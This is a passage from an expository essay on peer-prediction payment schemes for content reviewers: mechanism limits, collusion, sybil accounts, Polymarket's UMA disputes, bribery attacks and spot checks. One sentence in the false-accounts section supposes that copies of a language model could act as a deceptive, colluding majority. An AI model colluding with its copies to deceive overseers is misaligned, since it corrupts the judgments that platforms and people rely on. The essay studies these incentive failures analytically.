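Honest reviewers are therefore more likely to be fined than paid, though the prizes are large enough to make up for the fines. Scoring more posts together would reduce the variation, but two reviewers on a large platform may rarely have many posts in common. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs only one shared post, plus one other post from each reviewer.

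### How few posts are enough

Aznag and colleagues prove that a fixed scheme that satisfies the data processing inequality and pays nothing on average for unrelated reports needs at least four posts to pay anything on average for related ones. With two possible answers and four or five posts, every such scheme pays a multiple of the squared determinant on average. With six posts, other measures become possible.

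Scoring more detailed answers requires more posts. Kong (2026) proves in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that when both people choose among n answers, 2n tasks are necessary and sufficient. For a five-star rating, both reviewers must therefore rate at least ten posts that are alike before they are rated. A platform could find ten posts about a national election, but perhaps not ten about a local planning dispute.

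Even when the minimum is met, the payment can be too small to use. In the example with "supported", "misleading" and "false", the determinant of the joint table is only 0.0002. With six posts, honest reviewers would expect about 1.4 millionths of the top prize, so the prize would have to exceed $400,000 to cover 60 cents of reading. If every claim is either true or false and reviewers err independently, the determinant for three answers is always zero, however informative the reports, and so is the expected payment. Kong proves that when both people choose from the same number of answers, every fixed scheme that meets the conditions contains the squared determinant as a factor, so all such schemes share this weakness.

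If the two people choose from different numbers of answers, the one with more choices earns zero on average under every scheme that meets the conditions. For example, a professional fact-checker using a five-point scale would earn zero on average when compared with a volunteer who clicks "supported" or "unsupported". Kong first shows that the expected payment must be zero whenever one of a person's possible answers never occurs. Any report by the person with more choices is equivalent to a distorted version of such a case, and since distortion can't raise the payment, it stays at zero. So a platform can't get finer judgments on difficult posts by giving experts a longer scale than their peers.

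Correlated Agreement avoids these limits by assuming some knowledge of how answers are correlated. Another way to avoid them is to guard against fewer kinds of misreporting. Kong gives a four-task payment under which nobody gains by relabelling their findings or ignoring them. It works for any number of possible answers, whether or not the two people being compared have the same number. People can still gain by merging answers, however. In one of Kong's examples, a person with three possible answers raises their expected payment from 1/12 to 1/9 by merging two of them.

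The number of posts can also vary. One of Aznag and colleagues' designs uses three posts on average and pays for any correlation that helps predict the peer's answer, including the kinds the determinant misses. But if a reviewer and a peer both repeat their first answers on the second post, the platform keeps asking until the reviewer gives that first answer again, and pays more the longer this takes. A reviewer who understands the rule can raise the payment by avoiding that answer. A slower design prevents this because its payment doesn't grow with the number of posts.

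### Answers chosen together

Kong's guarantee for the determinant mechanism covers reviewers who apply one rule to each post separately. But reviewers often see a whole batch before they answer, and their answer on one post may depend on their answers to the others, as when a teacher avoids failing an entire class. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, shows that honesty remains a best response even when a reviewer chooses all their answers together, as long as their peers treat each post separately.

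The guarantee fails if the peers also coordinate their answers across posts. Suppose two reviewers ignore the posts and answer "supported", "unsupported", "supported", "unsupported" in the order in which the posts appear. Both determinants are 1, so the payment is 1. Honest reviewers earn an average of only 1/4 in Frongillo's example, where they never err and half the posts deserve each answer, and 0.0064 in the running example. A reviewer who answers honestly while their peer follows the pattern earns nothing on average. So the mechanism is neither dominantly truthful nor informed-truthful when reviewers can coordinate across posts.

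Showing each reviewer the posts in a different random order defeats this pattern. But reviewers can restore a common order if they can sort the posts by date, length or author. Batches with varied topics also make coordination easier, since reviewers could agree to mark alternate topics "unsupported".

Reviewers can also save effort without coordinating. A reviewer who knows how the platform pairs the posts can read one post in each pair and give the opposite answer for the other. In the running example, this earns the same 0.0064 as reading all four posts, if the peer is honest. The theorems don't cover this case because they concern what people report once they have their findings, and this reviewer never obtained two of them. If the platform draws the pairs at random after the answers are submitted, this trick earns half as much.

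### When reviewers know more than they can say

All these results assume that a reviewer's finding is one of the permitted answers. A reviewer of a post about a new drug might think the evidence decent but the headline exaggerated, and then have to pick the closest answer. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, model this by letting each person observe a number, such as how well supported a claim seems, and report "high" if it exceeds some cutoff. They ask which cutoffs people would keep using if they cared about their pay.

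Very few do. Suppose impressions follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between reviewers, and the platform asks them to mark the worst 10% of posts "unsupported". If a reviewer's impression of a post falls exactly at that cutoff, a peer's impression is likely to be fairly poor too, so the peer has a 23% chance of calling the post "unsupported", compared with the usual 10%. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, "unsupported" then earns 0.23 − 0.10 = 0.13 on average, while "supported" earns −0.13. Reviewers with slightly better impressions of their posts face nearly the same odds, so they also switch to "unsupported", and the cutoff rises.

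The cutoff for marking a post "unsupported" stops rising when reviewers mark half of all posts that way. Frongillo and colleagues find that this is the only stable cutoff when reviewers' impressions follow a bell-shaped distribution, and that the determinant mechanism and the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum lead to the same cutoff. Output agreement does worse, because any small departure from an even split grows until everybody gives the same answer. With lopsided distributions the stable cutoff moves, but the designer still can't choose it.

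So "unsupported" comes to mean roughly "worse than is typical here". Reviewers might mark a mediocre health claim "supported" among miracle cures and "unsupported" among summaries of clinical trials. When posts are sorted by topic, as the other mechanisms require, the same answer means something different in each topic. I think this is the most serious of the recent limits for a platform that wants to label posts, because it arises even when every reviewer reads carefully and nobody colludes.

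Frongillo and colleagues partly solve this problem. The platform asks for "low", "medium" or "high", scores these answers with a tuned version of Correlated Agreement, and then converts them to two labels itself. This makes more cutoffs stable, at least when impressions follow a bell-shaped distribution, but the platform still can't choose whatever cutoff it likes.

### Ranking posts instead

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids cutoffs by asking people to rank items. Each person's pay depends on how many pairs of items they and a peer put in the same order. This is output agreement applied to comparisons, which largely removes a dissenter's incentive to report the popular answer. If nothing distinguishes two posts beforehand, neither order is the popular one, and a reviewer's own impression is the best guide to the peer's.

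In the running example, suppose a reviewer finds one post "supported" and another "unsupported". The chance that a peer has the same two findings is 0.757 × 0.433 = 0.33, and the chance of the opposite two is 0.243 × 0.567 = 0.14. A peer whose findings differ between the posts therefore agrees with the reviewer's order about 70% of the time.

Chen and colleagues prove that honest ranking is the best reply to honest peers even when people's impressions are much richer than a ranking. Honest ranking is also at least as likely as any other ranking to earn any given amount or more, so it suits people who dislike risk, while the determinant mechanism's prizes and fines would not. Reviewers may differ in skill, and the platform can ask them to rank only some of the posts or pick the best few.

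The proof assumes that all the items are alike beforehand and that each reviewer is more likely to see any two in the right order than in the wrong one. The difficulty of the comparisons can vary within limits, because a close one only brings the reviewer's chance of being right nearer to half. The topics should not vary, because if everyone expects health rumours to rank below weather reports, a reviewer with a good health post and a poor weather post may earn more by following the stereotype. People could also agree to rank posts in the order the platform lists them. Chen and colleagues' stronger guarantee, that honesty earns more than other joint strategies, assumes that they don't coordinate this way. The experiments used simulated rankings and an existing dataset of sushi preferences, so they don't show how people would rank posts for money.

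A ranking also doesn't show where the cutoff between true and false posts lies. Reviewers can rank five false posts as easily as five true ones, and they would earn just as much for doing it well.

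## Agreement without information, and collusion

Every mechanism that pays reviewers by comparing their reports with each other lets them agree on something other than what they found. Some ways of doing this take no planning, while others need a shared cue, an agreed code or a full conspiracy.

### When nobody reads

Reviewers can agree most easily by all clicking "supported" without opening the post. They don't have to organise this, because a reviewer who suspects that the others aren't reading does best to click what they will probably click. In the running example, "supported" is the natural guess because it makes up 70% of honest findings. The result is an uninformative equilibrium, a stable pattern in which the reports contain no information about the posts.

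The table shows what each reviewer earns per post on average, in each mechanism's own units. Where the mechanism also asks for a prediction, the lazy reviewers predict that 100% will say "supported". For the Peer Truth Serum, the record for "supported" starts at 0.70 and C is 0.30.

| Mechanism | Everyone honest | Everyone clicks "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 2005 method, Brier score | 0.80 | 0.94 |
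| Robust BTS | 1.54 | 2.00 |
| Peer Truth Serum | 0.36 | 0.43 at first, 0.30 eventually |
| BTS | 0 | 0 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | 0.08 | 0 |
| Determinant mechanism | 0.0064 | 0 |

The first three mechanisms pay lazy reviewers more than honest ones, even before counting the time they save. Under the Peer Truth Serum, this advantage disappears as the public record comes to match the reviewers' answers. Under BTS, Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a group can't raise its information score above the honest level by agreeing in advance on a common answering rule. In the running example, that score falls from 0.07 to zero when everyone clicks "supported". But honest reviewers lose the same 0.07 on their predictions, so both groups total zero, and the lazy group still saves the time it would have spent reading.

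The last two mechanisms do pay honesty more, although the lazy pattern remains an equilibrium.

Kong and colleagues show how to repair the 2005 method when there are two possible answers. If the platform knows the prior, and one finding is more common than the other, it can choose the payments so that honesty pays more than every other equilibrium. For example, suppose six reviewers judge each post, and each pays a 25-cent fine whenever the other five all give the same answer. Reviewers can't influence their own fines, so the fine doesn't change anyone's best answer. Honest reviewers pay it on 30% of posts and lazy reviewers on every post. If the top payment is a dollar, honest reviewers average 72 cents after the fine and lazy ones 69. A larger fine would also offset the time that lazy reviewers save.

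Even then, a reviewer who expects the others to click "supported" loses by dissenting. Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium helps only if reviewers expect each other to choose it. Kong and colleagues point out that whoever runs a survey has good reason to tell participants about the honest equilibrium instead of just showing them the payments.

### Following the headline

The multi-task mechanisms pay nothing for constant answers, so lazy reviewers need answers that vary from post to post but still match each other's. They can base these answers on any feature they can all see at a glance, such as a headline's tone. Suppose half of all headlines have a calm tone, and every reviewer marks those posts "supported" and the rest "unsupported". Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule then pays each reviewer 0.5, compared with 0.08 for honest work. The determinant mechanism pays each of them 0.25 instead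 of 0.0064, and a payment equal to the mutual information between their answers would rise from 0.0175 to 0.69.

This is consistent with the theorem that distortion can't add information, which assumes that a reviewer's finding is everything the reviewer knows about a peer's report. Here the reviewer also knows the tone of the headline, and if the peer reports the tone, the reviewer does best by reporting it too.

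Suppose a post's tone is unrelated to its truth, and some reviewers follow the tone while the rest report honestly. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a reviewer does better by following the tone than by reporting honestly once more than 14% of their peers follow it. If reading a post costs ten cents and a point is worth $2.50, the threshold is 7%.

When tone is a rough guide to the truth, following it pays almost as well as reading the posts, even if everybody else is honest. Suppose 95% of posts with calm headlines are true and 65% of the others are, so 80% are true overall. Against honest peers, a reviewer who reads only headlines scores 0.075, while one who reads the posts scores 0.08. The careful reader also has a reason to lie. If that reader finds a calm post "unsupported", 72% of peers will find it "supported", compared with 70% for posts in general, so reporting the problem lowers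 the reader's expected payment.

If a platform can identify the low-effort signal, in this case tone, it can stop rewarding it by grouping posts by tone, as it would by topic, and comparing them only within each group. Reviewers who follow the tone then score zero. Honest reviewers in the example still score 0.069 on average, slightly less than before, because they no longer get credit for agreement that anyone could have predicted from the headline.

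Sorting works only for the features on the platform's list. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 groups, and two reviewers will rarely have judged several posts in the same group. The platform can instead hide some features, such as the author's name and the number of likes, but it can't hide which politician a post attacks. Reviewers could also follow a list that somebody circulates in a private chat, which the platform would never see. Checking a random sample of posts doesn't require a list of features, because it compares reports with the truth.

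### Swapped labels

Reviewers who do read the posts might agree to report "supported" when they mean "unsupported" and the reverse. Swapping the labels loses no information, so a group that wants to make false posts look respectable can do this and still receive full pay.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, show that without some knowledge of the prior, a platform can't guarantee that honesty pays more than swapping labels, even if it collects predictions as well as answers. Imagine a second community whose members find "unsupported" exactly when members of the first find "supported". If the first community is honest and the second swaps its labels, the platform receives identical reports and predictions from both, so it must pay them the same. It must also pay them the same if the first swaps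 and the second is honest. So if honesty paid more than swapping in the first community, swapping would pay more than honesty in the second.

A platform that knows which community it faces can avoid this problem. In the running example, the 2005 method translates "supported" into a forecast of 0.757 and "unsupported" into 0.567. A member of a swapping group who finds "unsupported" expects only 43.3% of the others to say "supported". That is closer to 0.567 than to 0.757, so this reviewer earns more by answering honestly than by swapping.

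Kong and Schoenebeck designed the Disagreement Mechanism for platforms that don't know the prior. It asks more than three people for an answer and a prediction each. Each person earns more by agreeing with the others, but the group as a whole earns more when its members' predictions differ. Honest reviewers in the running example predict 0.757 or 0.567, depending on what they found, and the group's payment grows with the gap between such predictions. If dissenters say "supported" half of the time, the gap shrinks from 0.19 to 0.095, and if everyone always says "supported", it vanishes. Reviewers who share a plan will each use it to agree with the others, which raises their individual pay but lowers the group's. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that honesty pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except for swapped labels, which pay the same.

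In practice, swapped labels are the least worrying of the failures so far. Swapping works only if nearly all reviewers do it, and a reviewer who swaps alone scores −0.08 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. A few posts whose truth the platform already knows would also reveal the swap.

### Organised collusion

Jurca and Faltings classify collusion by three conditions that affect what colluders can achieve. The first is whether everyone can join the scheme or some reviewers stay honest. The second is whether the colluders all follow one rule, which a single public blog post could spread, or take different parts, which requires somebody to know who each colluder is. The third is whether they can pay each other.

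| | One rule for all, no side payments | Different parts, no side payments | Different parts and side payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can join | Honesty can be the only equilibrium | Dishonest equilibria always exist, but none need benefit everyone | No payment rule works |
| Some reviewers stay honest | Suitable payments existed in every simulation | Honesty can be the only equilibrium | Suitable payments exist but may be very expensive |

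Jurca and Faltings consider only deterministic strategies. They leave out groups whose members can pay each other but must all use the same strategy, because they consider such groups unrealistic.

If everyone belongs to the group and can share the money, no payment rule can make their reports depend on what they found. A payment rule calculates payments from the reports alone, so whatever the members found, the group will submit the reports with the highest total payment and compensate any member who did badly.

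An example with four reviewers shows what changes in the easier cases. Suppose the platform pays mainly for being in a majority of three:

- "Unsupported" earns $2 if exactly two of the other three reviewers also say it.
- "Supported" earns $1 if exactly two of the other three also say it.
- Contradicting three reviewers who all agree earns one cent.

With the running example's probabilities, a reviewer whose peers are honest earns the most by being honest too, about 41 cents on average. If everyone clicks the same answer, they all earn nothing, and any one of them could gain a cent by switching. Everyone swapping the labels isn't stable either. Jurca and Faltings prove that such a scheme needs at least four reports, because fewer reports can't split in enough different ways to reward honesty without also rewarding unanimity.

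The scheme fails once reviewers can agree to give different answers. Three of them can say "unsupported" on every post and the fourth "supported", without anyone reading the posts. The three earn $2 each, the fourth earns a cent, and nobody gains by deviating alone. Jurca and Faltings respond by paying the cent to a reviewer who joins a unanimous group instead of one who contradicts it. The fourth reviewer then prefers to join the other three, and all four earn a cent. No remaining equilibrium pays everyone more than honesty does.

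But if the reviewers can pay each other, the three can compensate the fourth so that each of the four earns $1.50. Taking turns as the fourth reviewer would have the same effect without payments between them. Jurca and Faltings analyse one product at a time, so their guarantees don't cover groups that review together repeatedly, as reviewers on a platform could easily do.

All these results assume that colluders make their plans before they see the post. If they talk afterwards, even just in a group chat, each reviewer can know what the others will report. To reward honest reports, the platform would then have to pay more for "supported" to a reviewer who found "supported" and more for "unsupported" to one who found "unsupported", even when the other reports are the same. No payment rule can do this, because the platform can't see what a reviewer found. This is true even if the colluders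 can't pay each other.

Honest reviewers make collusion much easier to prevent, even if the platform doesn't know who they are. Jurca and Faltings looked for payments that would make honesty each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders did. They proved that no such payments exist if more than half of the reviewers collude. In simulations of 5,000 random problems, protection was almost free when less than a third colluded, but its cost grew exponentially above that level.

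Some people distort their judgments without any agreement because they compete with the people they judge. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys evidence that employees gave coworkers lower grades when competing with them for promotion, and that entrepreneurs favoured friends and family when their reports affected who got loans. Creators who review each other's posts while sharing a fixed pool of money would be tempted to do both. One remedy is an impartial mechanism, under which a person's reports can't affect their own chance of winning. For example, a platform could split creators into two groups with separate pools and have each group judge the other. Creators would then have no competitors to sabotage among the people they judge, but they could still favour friends in the other group.

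### False accounts

One person with many accounts can do everything that a group with side payments can, since that person receives all the accounts' payments. This person can also become the majority without persuading anyone else to take part.

Even a reviewer who reads every post can gain by using false accounts. Suppose one person owns 10% of the accounts, reads each post once and submits the same finding from all of them. When Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule compares two of these accounts, they agree perfectly on the same post and score 0.42. Including comparisons with other people's accounts, each of the owner's accounts averages 0.114, which is 43% more than an honest reviewer with a single account earns, and the owner collects this on every account for the same reading. Once the owner has more than half of the accounts, tossing a coin for each post and submitting the result from every account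 earns a higher score than reporting the finding, even if reading takes no effort. Copies of one language model could act in the same way, and a deceptive majority of models would be just as hard to outvote.

In theory, a single honest report is enough to stop this. Jurca and Faltings treat all the answers from one person's accounts as a single forecast of the honest reviewer's answer, and set the payments so that their total is a proper score for that forecast. The owner then earns the most by submitting exactly as many "supported" answers as their accounts found. But the cost grows exponentially once one person controls more than half of the reports, and the platform must know how many accounts that person has. The proof also assumes that every account has its own independent finding, whereas someone who reads a post once and answers five times has only one finding.

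Making accounts expensive or verifying who owns them is therefore more practical. Blockchain systems often assign votes to tokens instead of accounts, so splitting tokens among many accounts brings no extra votes. However, anyone with enough money can then openly buy a majority.

### Token votes that settle bets

The betting site Polymarket relies on such a vote when its users disagree about what happened. It settles bets through UMA, a system that accepts a proposed outcome unless someone challenges it. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that the proposer typically deposits $750, which a challenger must match. If the dispute reaches a vote, holders of the UMA token decide the outcome. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), they submit hidden votes and reveal them later, the process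 takes two to four days, and anyone who votes against the result loses part of their stake.

This is output agreement with large sums at stake. A survey of these markets, *SoK* (2025), observes that voters have an incentive to match the majority whether or not the majority is right. The system often works anyway because the truth is the most obvious answer to agree on.

Most bets on Polymarket never need a vote. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposed outcomes and only 1,604 disputes, about 1%, and a first dispute can restart the question instead of sending it to a vote. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that more than half of the disputes arose because someone had proposed an outcome too early. These figures suggest that agreement works reasonably well when anyone can look up the answer, although an undisputed outcome isn't necessarily correct.

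The best-known failure came in March 2025, after Polymarket's users had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine and the United States would reach a minerals deal by the end of the month. There was no deal, but someone proposed "yes", and the vote upheld that answer after others challenged it. A large token holder swayed the vote, according to *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* on Web3 Is Going Just Great, a site that tracks failures in the cryptocurrency industry. Polymarket admitted that the result went against its users' expectations but paid no refunds.

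It is less clear how much one person did. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, repeats a claim that a single holder cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes, through three accounts. Since an outcome needs 65% to pass, other voters must have supplied at least 40 percentage points. They may have made an honest mistake, or they may have expected the large holder to win and voted with them to avoid the penalty for being in the minority, a fear that *SoK* warns about. If money was the motive, the scheme worked poorly, because *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* reports that none of the participants seems to have made a large profit.

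Voting power has remained concentrated. In October 2025, according to *SoK*, five wallets held 45.6% of the votes and thirteen held more than 65%, enough to decide any question. In June 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that nine holders controlled half of the voting power. That bet required a "permanent" end to hostilities between the United States and Iran, and traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement counted. A lawsuit the following month alleged that Polymarket's process for settling bets was open to manipulation (Vigna, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, 2026).

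The Iran dispute differs from the Ukrainian one because reasonable people could read its contract in different ways. *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) describes a similar problem from December 2025, when voters had to decide whether a limited test of Polymarket's own American site counted as a launch. No payment rule can reward voters for finding the correct answer when the question doesn't have one. Many claims in online posts are equally vague, so a platform would have to decide what a claim means before paying anyone to judge it.

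UMA's defenders argue that buying enough tokens to corrupt a vote would cost more than the vote could earn. Liu, Yang and colleagues tested this on 3,029 challenged markets, estimating an attacker's possible gain from the money still bet on each one. In 24 of them (under 1%), the possible gain exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote, and an attacker can choose to target such markets. A successful attacker also keeps the tokens, since UMA penalises only the losing side. The main cost is that the tokens may lose value once people stop trusting the system, and *SoK* points out that a lower token price makes the next attack cheaper.

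Liu, Yang and colleagues propose letting anyone appeal a vote to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes of people who voted for a false outcome. The design is sensible, but it reintroduces a verifier. In their simulations, if checking the evidence cost each voter $1 on average, rewards of about $120 per market attracted enough honest voters in 99% of the markets that the system could secure.

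### The bribe that nobody collects

An attacker can corrupt a vote without owning any votes or spending any money. In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes a bribe devised by Andrew Miller that can do this. Suppose each voter earns a dollar for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The attacker promises $1.01 to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins.

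| | You vote for the true answer | You vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer wins | $1.00 | $1.01, from the attacker |
| The false answer wins | $0 | $1.00 |

Voting for the false answer now pays more whatever the others do. If everyone votes for it, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing. Voters need only believe that the attacker would pay if the attack failed, and an automatic contract that holds the money in advance can guarantee that payment.

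Buterin considers several defences. Paul Sztorc proposed the simplest, which makes voters put down a large deposit and takes it from the minority when a vote is close. With a deposit of $10, the attacker would have to promise more than $11 per voter. The attack would still cost nothing if it worked, but fewer people could credibly promise that much. Another defence lets each round of voting decide who deserved payment in the previous round, which is meant to force an attacker to corrupt every future round too. But paying to corrupt one round far in the future would be enough, because voters in each earlier round would expect the next one to reward the false answer.

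Voters could also try to cheat the attacker. If 51% vote for the truth and 49% for the falsehood, the truth wins and the attacker has to pay nearly half the voters. Buterin explains that this arrangement is fragile because each voter who is supposed to vote for the truth would earn more by switching, and once enough of them switch, the falsehood wins.

The argument assumes that voters care only about money and that nobody makes a competing offer. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a reply on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even the simplest version of the vote may be somewhat resistant, because people who would lose money from a false result have a reason to offer bribes of their own. Buterin himself notes that Bitcoin's method of agreeing on transactions has the same weakness in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough participants are honest that attackers can't be sure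 of winning. But his follow-up, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), argues that if an attacker is large enough to succeed, the attack costs nothing and others have an incentive to join it.

Content reviewers would be much cheaper to bribe than token holders. If ten reviewers each earn a dollar for matching the majority, the author of a false post has to set aside only $10.10 and can expect to get it back. Unlike a public blockchain, a platform can keep each reviewer's answer secret, so the author can't tell who has earned the bribe. But reviewers who want the money could prove how they voted by recording their screens.

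## Checking a random sample

Reviewers who copy a headline's tone or take a bribe can all agree with each other, but they can't change what a trusted fact-checker finds. A platform that can check even a few posts can therefore base part of reviewers' pay on whether their answers match the fact-checker's findings. In these spot checks, the platform picks the posts at random after the reviewers have answered, so nobody knows in advance which answers will be checked.

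### What to pay on a checked post

A bonus for each correct answer fails in the running example because a reviewer who always says "supported" is right slightly more often than one who does the work and reports honestly. A larger bonus or more frequent checks would only increase the lazy reviewer's advantage in expected pay.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) avoids this problem by adapting Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. In a simple version, the platform pays a bonus B if the reviewer's answer matches the verified answer, and deducts B if it also matches the verified answer to a different post.

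| Strategy | Matches the verified answer | Matches the answer to a different post | Average gain per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.16B |
| Always "supported" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Following the headline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last row assumes that half of all headlines are calm and that tone has nothing to do with truth.

Suppose that reading a post now costs two cents, and that the platform checks a share q of posts. Reading pays if

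0.16 × qB ≥ 0.02, so qB ≥ 0.125

A $1 bonus requires checking one post in eight, and a $5 bonus requires checking one in forty. The other reviewers' answers don't enter the calculation, so honesty is the best choice whatever they do.

Unlike the peer mechanisms, spot checks reward the insider for honesty even when no one else knows that a document is forged, as long as the fact-checker can discover the forgery. On a checked post, the insider gains 0.8B on average by saying "unsupported" and loses 0.8B by lying.

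A headline is harder to deal with when its tone partly predicts whether the post is true. If 95% of posts with calm headlines and 65% of the others are true, judging by the headline gains 0.15B per check, and honest work is worth the effort only if qB is at least 2. The platform can fix this by choosing a comparison post whose headline has the same tone. Judging by the headline then gains nothing, and the required qB falls to about 0.15.

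### Why peer prediction can raise the number of checks

Checks leave most answers unscored. Gao and colleagues prove that scoring those answers against other reviewers' answers can increase the number of checks a platform needs.

In the model, each reviewer can either spend effort to learn something useful about an item or observe a low-quality signal without effort. That signal is unrelated to the item's quality but is the same for every reviewer. The platform checks each item with a fixed probability. On unchecked items, one scheme pays a constant amount and the other pays a peer-prediction score.

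Suppose the platform in the running example pays Dasgupta and Ghosh's peer score on every post, at a dollar a point, in addition to the bonus for checked posts. If everyone else follows the headline, a reviewer who does the same earns 50 cents a post from the peer score, and an honest reviewer earns nothing from it. The checks must make up the difference as well as the cost of reading:

0.16 × qB − 0.02 ≥ 0.50, so qB ≥ 3.25

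That is 26 times what checks alone require. The platform could accept a weaker result, in which following the headline is still an equilibrium but pays reviewers less than if they were all honest. Honest reviewers then earn 8 cents a post from each other, but qB must still be at least 2.75.

Gao and colleagues' scheme is a little less demanding because it drops the peer score on checked posts. With a bonus of $5, the rates at which honesty beats following the headline, when everyone else follows it, are:

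| Payment | Share of posts to check |
|---|---|
| Checks alone | 2.5% |
| Checks, with peer scores on unchecked posts | 40% |
| Checks, with peer scores on all posts | 65% |

These figures apply when a reviewer reports either the finding or the headline, as in Gao and colleagues' model. A reviewer who has read the post could also combine the two, for instance by reporting any problem they find and otherwise following the headline. With peer scores on all posts, complete honesty beats every such combination only when qB exceeds 4.375.

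The general theorem compares two checking rates. The first is the lowest rate at which checks alone make honesty the best choice whatever others do. The second is the lowest rate at which, with peer scores added, universal honesty pays everyone at least as well as any other equilibrium. The second rate is never lower than the first if, with no checks and no cost of reading, following the free signal is an equilibrium of the peer mechanism that pays everyone at least as well as honesty.

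The proof follows the same steps as the example. To make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, the platform must either break up the group of reviewers who follow the headline or make honesty pay more than following it. In both cases, the incentive from the checks must be large enough to make up for both the peer payments that honest reviewers give up and the effort of reviewing honestly.

Gao and colleagues show that output agreement, the Peer Truth Serum, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, Correlated Agreement and the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum meet the condition when the free signal takes each value equally often. They exclude the 2005 method, which requires knowing the prior, and the original Bayesian Truth Serum, which requires a very large crowd.

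### What happens without a shared signal

The result depends on how many reviewers actually follow the same headline. With peer scores on every post, the running example gives these requirements:

| Share of peers who follow the headline | qB needed with peer scores | qB needed with checks alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.125 |
| 25% | 0.53 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 1.44 | 0.125 |
| 100% | 3.25 | 0.125 |

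Peer scores reduce the number of checks needed as long as fewer than about 14% of peers follow the headline. If reviewers have no shared signal and the lazy ones can only repeat one answer, honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward, even without checks. Ruling out the lazy equilibrium still requires a qB of 0.125.

Perfect agreement on a signal that takes no effort to observe is an extreme assumption. Gao and colleagues relax it in a later version, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020). There the signal may be partly correlated with quality, and they prove the same theorem. They concede that students in a large class might not all grade an essay on the same superficial feature, but argue that several features combined could lead them to similar grades.

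Xu, Zhang and colleagues reply in *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) that the theorem assumes its conclusion. If reading is free, any positive rate of checking makes honesty worthwhile. A peer mechanism that pays a headline-following group more than an honest one is then equivalent to no checks, so it can hardly reduce the number required. They also object that Gao and colleagues fix the size of the bonus, when a platform could check less often and pay a larger bonus per check. Xu and colleagues still accept that the theorem may be a strong criticism in practice. People who label AI answers, for example, can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true.

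Xu and colleagues propose measuring a peer mechanism by the share of tasks a platform would have to check to motivate people equally well. They simulated 50 workers who each labelled 50 items, with five workers per item and pay based on rank. When the goal was to keep workers careful 60% of the time, output agreement and the Peer Truth Serum each worked as well as checking more than 60% of the items, and Correlated Agreement worked as well as checking a little under 50%. The determinant mechanism did badly because its scores were very noisy. When workers made little effort, all the peer mechanisms were equivalent to checking fewer items, because each worker's score then depended on careless peers.

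These values are probably too high for online content. In the simulation, careless workers gave random answers and everyone reported what they saw, so nobody could coordinate on a headline. This is also why output agreement could rank near the top, even though it is the easiest mechanism to exploit.

### Choosing whom to audit

A platform can also save checks by checking some answers more often than others. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) proposes paying a fixed reward when a checked answer matches the trusted one and nothing otherwise. This simple payment failed in the running example, but it works if the platform checks the rarer answer more often. With a reward of $1 and a reading cost of two cents, the paper's formula requires checks on 5% of "supported" answers and 20% of "unsupported" ones. A reviewer who always says "supported"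 then earns an average of 0.05 × 0.80 × $1, or 4 cents a post. An honest reviewer earns 6 cents, or the same 4 cents after the cost of reading. With three reviewers per post, the platform must check about 14% of posts.

Like the Peer Truth Serum, this rule favours rare answers, but it raises the chance of payment instead of the amount. The platform must know how common each answer is and how reliable its reviewers are.

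Where a fixed audit rate does work, varying it can greatly reduce the number of checks. Zarkoob and colleagues give an example in which 80% of assignments are good, graders are 90% accurate and the reward is 25 times the cost of effort. With three graders per assignment, a fixed rate requires checking 50% of assignments, while the variable rate requires checking only 18%. With ten graders, the variable rate requires checking 23%, because there is a greater chance that at least one grader gives an answer that triggers the higher rate.

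The best rule doesn't use what the other graders said, even though disagreement looks like a good reason to check. It also sometimes doesn't score a grader against a check that the teaching assistant has already done for somebody else. Using every available check would reward the common answer too often and give the assistant more work.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study people who report their own score and always want a higher one. A platform would face this problem if it paid creators according to the share of their posts they said were accurate. Meir and colleagues' rule gives everyone who reports a score below some cutoff γ the cutoff itself, without a check. It audits a higher report r with probability

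(r − γ) / (r + ξ)

where ξ is the largest fine the rule allows. A liar loses the score and pays the fine if caught, and the formula sets the audit rate so that any lie earns exactly γ on average.

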